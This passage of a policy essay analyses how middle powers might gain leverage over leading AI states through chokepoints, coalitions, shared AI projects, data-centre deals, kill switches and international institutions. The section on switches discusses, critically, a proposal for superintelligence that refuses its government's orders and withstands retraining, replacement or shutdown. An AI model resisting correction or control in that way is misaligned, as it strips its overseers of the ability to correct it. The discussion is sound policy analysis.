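Suppose American models are worth 10 points to Japan, and Japan would get 2 points with no foreign frontier AI at all. The United States could demand concessions worth almost 8 points in return for access. If Japan could get 6 points by using Chinese models, the United States could demand only about 4. It would also have to worry about Japanese equipment going to its rival. But if American sanctions would take away 5 of those 6 points, Japan would be worse off using Chinese models than having no foreign frontier AI, so the Chinese option would give it no leverage.

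The Dutch experience suggests that Washington may not take such threats seriously. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations over ASML's exports between 2022 and 2024. None of the Americans cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

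ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego and builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. A Dutch refusal to deliver them would therefore start a fight that the Dutch would probably lose. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only under three conditions:

1. The leading power cannot easily replace what it would lose.
2. Losing it would hurt the leading power more than the middle power.
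3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough to matter.

ASML clearly meets the first condition and seems to fail the other two. However, the officials were discussing sales to China, and nobody expected the Netherlands to wreck its most valuable company over those sales. A Dutch government that thought its independence was at stake might accept far greater losses, which would make its threat easier to believe.

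A government also has to get the company to cooperate. *The Limits of Leverage* points out that Western governments have little practice at this, and that entrepreneurs may avoid countries that use successful firms as leverage.

Several countries could pool their chokepoints to make retaliation easier to withstand. *The Future's Not Set* describes a coalition that Judith Dada outlined in *The Economist* after the United States cut off Fable 5. It would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Its members would still face the coalition problems in the bargaining models, because each would prefer that the others retaliate.

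Advisers disagree about whether a middle power should align with the United States or China or stay flexible. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" gain leverage from their flexibility, because they have ties to both powers without belonging to either camp. Chatham House thinks the most coherent course for many middle powers is to align deliberately with one of them. Staying flexible seems better for a country whose help both powers want. A country with little to offer may get more by committing early, before its support loses its value.

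### A coalition against both superpowers

Under Davidson's plan, the allies would help the United States win the race and use their leverage to make sure that it rewards them. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal from late 2025, is more pessimistic about siding with a superpower. It calls this a "Vassal's Wager", in which the ally can only hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty. It argues that middle powers should instead try to stop every country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

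Members of the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued more dangerous research, the members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Acting at the same time would spread any retaliation among them.

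The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so a country could sign early without provoking a superpower on its own. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have more than enough GDP, but less than half the necessary population. The coalition would probably need India or several other large developing countries, many of which have so far been more interested in getting AI than in stopping it.

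Washington could also threaten members one at a time. Suppose the coalition has ten members and each expects to gain 5 points from it. Washington threatens one of them with tariffs that would make it lose 8 points, so that member leaves. The coalition could prevent this by sharing the loss among all ten members, at 0.8 points each. But if Washington imposed the same tariffs on all ten, each would lose 8 points and sharing would not help.

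The proposal's designers did not address this at first but have since suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 points would keep a member in, because staying under the tariffs leaves it 3 points worse off than if it had never joined. But a country that expected the tariffs would refuse to join.

The better reply is that the coalition needs members whose leaders truly fear superintelligence. A prime minister who thinks that even the best outcome is American domination of her country would value the coalition at far more than 5 points, and tariffs would not change her mind. This is convincing for such governments, but there may be too few of them to reach the 20% thresholds.

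The coalition would also have to form soon. Its designers concede that once the superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. In Fearon's terms, the losses from the same embargo matter less as the stakes rise. The coalition would then have to rely on military threats, which most of its members could not carry out against the United States or China.

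### Building a fallback

A weaker state can instead try to make a cut-off less effective by building its own AI. Like the Chinese models in the example of Japan, a domestic system would reduce what Washington could demand for continued access, even if it didn't match the American system.

The most ambitious version of this idea is to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to compete alone. It argues that these countries will otherwise be dependent if they adopt foreign systems and weak if they don't. Pooling their resources could let them share the fixed cost of training.

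Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes a Canadian who has spent decades in California. But moving home may be becoming more attractive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

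Estimates of the cost of competing in advanced AI differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a competitive project would need about $500 billion over four years, and at least $100 billion more if it started six months later. His figure is probably the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, because leading companies train many models and run thousands of experiments. He thinks wealthy democracies could afford it but doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay.

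The bigger weakness is that the project would depend on the United States, the country it was meant to protect against. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. Leicht estimates that the project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, plus American coding agents until it could build its own. Washington could block access to either, or retaliate by imposing tariffs and withholding intelligence from Europe.

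Leicht proposes that the coalition use the chip supply chain as leverage. It would keep supplying its lithography machines and memory exclusively to the United States, and in return would buy some of the finished chips. He also suspects that Washington would not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop. Counting on that is risky after June 2026, when the United States showed it was willing to restrict models it considered dangerous.

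Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes the more modest goal of preserving enough choice for middle powers to avoid subordination while they continue to depend on American and Chinese technology. They could stockpile chips, make their software easy to move between cloud providers, and store openly available models in case they lost access to better ones. They would focus their own development on systems for settings such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

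Even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Brookings suggests that governments commit to buying from each other's companies, which would give those companies revenue to borrow against. It also acknowledges that some dependence on the United States would remain. For example, Washington could still disrupt Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, because the project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

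This modest version seems more useful in the near term than a frontier model. It would help a hospital keep running during a dispute like the one in June 2026, but it would do little to protect a country against a rival's superintelligence.

### Offering what force cannot take

Some assets are worth much less without their owner's cooperation. An army could seize a robotics factory, but it would still need the engineers who know how to adjust the machines. Leicht expects AI companies to want close partnerships with such factories, because a model can design a component and then use production results to improve the design. He advises middle powers to modernise their factories now for such partnerships.

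Countries without such factories could host data centres. In a deal Leicht calls compute-for-access, a country would let an AI company build a large data centre within about two years. In return, the company would promise to offer its models there whenever it offered them to American customers. If the US government later tried to restrict that country's access, the company would lobby on the country's behalf to protect its own contracts.

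Leicht prefers deals with companies because deals with the US government tend to spread to other subjects. In December 2025, for example, the US government brought food safety standards into its technology talks with Britain. But a company's promise may not mean much if its government overrules it, as the US government overruled Anthropic over Fable 5.

Leicht replies that Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, so foreign customers were not at a disadvantage. But the order targeted only foreign nationals, and with reliable nationality checks it would have produced the unequal access that these deals are meant to prevent. Company lobbying is more likely to help in ordinary trade disputes than when officials see a threat to national security.

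The United States could also buy the factories or build its own. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht, notes that the country would have an incentive to bring this production home and cut out its allies. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign investment, since an owner who doesn't foresee what AI will do for a factory may sell it for a fraction of its future value. Screening can prevent a cheap sale, but it can't stop an American company from building a better factory at home.

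### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A leading state may also choose to share benefits or power with weaker states. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it significantly. Monitored access to a model that Washington can switch off is benefit-sharing, while unmonitored access to Washington's best models, or a real vote on how it uses them, is power-sharing. The line is blurry because a large enough irreversible payment also makes a country more powerful.

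Benefits may be enough when the leader wants something modest, such as a country's help in stopping dangerous AI from spreading. They are unlikely to be enough when the other state would have to give up its means of holding the leader to the deal:

1. The United States offers China model access worth 20 points a year if China ends its frontier AI programme.
2. Once the programme is gone, China could get only 2 points by resisting.
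3. The United States could then reduce the benefits to 2 points, so China refuses the original offer.
4. If the United States also gave China the power to halt American AI projects, and China could use that power to secure 20 points, China could rely on the deal.

This would permanently weaken the American bargaining position. Washington would have reason to accept that only if it expected to lose more without a deal, for instance because China might otherwise attack American data centres before the United States gained a decisive advantage. A leader is therefore most likely to share power with the states that could do it the most damage, while a weaker state such as Belgium should expect a share of the benefits rather than power.

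Measures short of full power-sharing are sometimes enough. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so it could resume work if the United States broke its promises. The leading state could also build a record of keeping small commitments, ratify a treaty or place assets in escrow. All of these measures may fail once advanced AI lets the leading state break its word with few consequences, so the weaker state has to secure lasting control before then.

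### Switches, and AI that refuses orders

Davidson borrows Plan A's idea of making data centres easy to destroy and applies it to the chips-for-access deal. Allies would keep supplying chips but demand kill switches on American data centres. If the United States developed superintelligence and then withdrew access, the allies could destroy the data centres.

This threat is in one way more credible than the one in Plan A, where a country that destroyed its rival's compute would expect to lose its own. Allies that had already lost access would have less to protect, but they would still have to fear American retaliation.

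Davidson has a second plan in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Its allies would demand that American superintelligence refuse to help crush them. He wants allies with nuclear weapons to keep forces that could survive a first strike, which would give them more leverage in making this demand. The United States could still grow far richer than its allies, but its AI would never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson argues optimistically that this would be a small sacrifice because the United States has little interest in taking over its allies. The dispute over Greenland suggests that this is not always true.

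Davidson himself raises the most serious objection. A determined government could retrain the AI, replace it with a more powerful one, change the law or bomb the computers it runs on. A binding commitment would have to survive all of these, so the United States would have to permanently give AI military and political power. He recognises that Americans might find this insane. The commitment would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to check how the AI was trained and predict who would win a struggle between it and the government.

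He thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear moment at which humans lose the ability to take back control. That might be easier for Americans to accept, but it would leave the allies unsure when they could start relying on the commitment.

Another proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would spread control more widely. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities. The organisation and each member state would have ways to stop dangerous projects. France, Britain or the EU could start a coalition open to all countries and announce what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene.

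Giving many governments a switch creates its own dangers. If 20 states each had a 2% chance of wrongly shutting down the system in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about one in three. A government could also threaten to use its switch to win an unrelated dispute. To limit these risks, states would use shared switches first and act alone only in extreme cases. But if several states had to agree to a shutdown, a superpower could block it by bribing or threatening fewer governments. The proposal also depends on the superpowers moving their compute into the shared facilities, and the weaker states have no obvious way to make them do so.

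### What institutions add

Political scientists who study "strategies of the weak" look at how states with few resources influence international organisations. Such states can form coalitions or link one issue to another. They can use an organisation's rules, try to change those rules, take a dispute to a different organisation or threaten to leave. They can also appeal to principles that stronger states have already accepted, as small island states did in climate talks when they argued that polluters should pay.

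Voting rules can make a small state's consent valuable. Countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council tend to get bailouts from the International Monetary Fund faster and on better terms. An AI treaty might give such countries similar leverage. If the United States and China wanted the council to impose limits on states that had not signed, they would need nine of its 15 votes. Even with all five permanent members in favour, they would need four of the ten elected members, any of which could ask for chips or model access in return.

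A rival institution, like a rival supplier, can give weaker states an alternative. When developing countries threatened to create their own development fund at the United Nations, the World Bank responded by creating a new branch for poor countries. In July 2026, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

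Washington seems to see competing initiatives as a threat. Brookings describes a draft letter, which Reuters reported in August, in which the State Department tells countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI project run by Europe and Japan, so a government might have to give up one of these sources of leverage to keep the other.

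Institutions also help small states that lack staff or expertise. Some Pacific island states share a diplomatic mission in Geneva because none could easily staff one alone. St Lucia won the right to choose its own delegation at World Trade Organization hearings, which let it bring in outside experts. Small states in AI talks could share a team of engineers to check whether a proposed limit was necessary or just convenient for the leading state.

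None of these proposals forces a leading state to give anything up. As Steinberg found at the WTO, powerful members can use outside pressure to get around an organisation's formal equality. Some weak states stay away from contentious UN votes to avoid being punished for their choice. Institutions seem to help weaker states most when the stronger state wants something from those institutions, such as legal authority or broad participation.

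### When more leverage makes things worse

A state that can see its rival's leverage growing has a reason to act before it does. In the earlier two-year example, A could get 170 points in total by using force in the first year. Suppose B is about to gain control of a mineral that A needs:

1. Next year, coercion will still work 90% of the time, but it will cost A 45 points instead of 5. It will be worth only 45 to A.
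2. If B uses all of its new leverage, A will get just 45 points next year. Even if B gives A all 100 points this year, A's total is 145, so it uses force now.
3. If A expects the two of them to split next year's gains equally, it can get about 72 points next year and 172 in total, so it waits.

B is therefore safer if A believes that B will use only part of its new leverage, but B may find that hard to promise. Long-term supply contracts could help, because breaking them would also harm B's reputation with other customers.

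A fallback can be more provocative than a chokepoint. If B's own AI system would cut A's chance of success next year to 50%, A would use force now, as in the earlier example. If B were an American ally, the United States would probably ban chip exports to it rather than launch an air strike. But a project that came close to superintelligence might face a harsher response. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the claim that states would attack a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence first. A middle power would be poorly placed to respond in kind.

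The more common danger is that the stronger state builds its own supply. If B's mineral lets it take an extra 10 points a year from A, A recovers the cost of a 40-point replacement in four years. If B takes only 2 extra points a year, A needs 20 years to recover the cost and may not bother. *The Limits of Leverage* compares a chokepoint to a bee's sting, which works only once. South Korea's response to Japan's chemical restrictions in 2019 fits that comparison, but the arithmetic suggests that a supplier can use its position for a long time if it doesn't ask for too much.

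Brookings goes further and warns middle powers not to treat their chokepoints as a means of pressure, because that would invite confrontation. It still hopes that making mutual dependence more visible will encourage restraint. This can work only if Washington thinks its allies might withhold supplies in an emergency, so Brookings is in effect advising them to leave the threat unspoken. That may be sensible for an ally in a trade dispute, but the Dutch case suggests that Washington can overlook an unspoken threat.

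Davidson expects the allies' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so he recommends that they make demands throughout rather than wait, starting with small ones. They could ask to see the rules that govern the AI systems the American government uses, and argue that powerful military AI should obey international law. Washington could grant requests like these without giving up much, and would have little reason to replace its suppliers over them.
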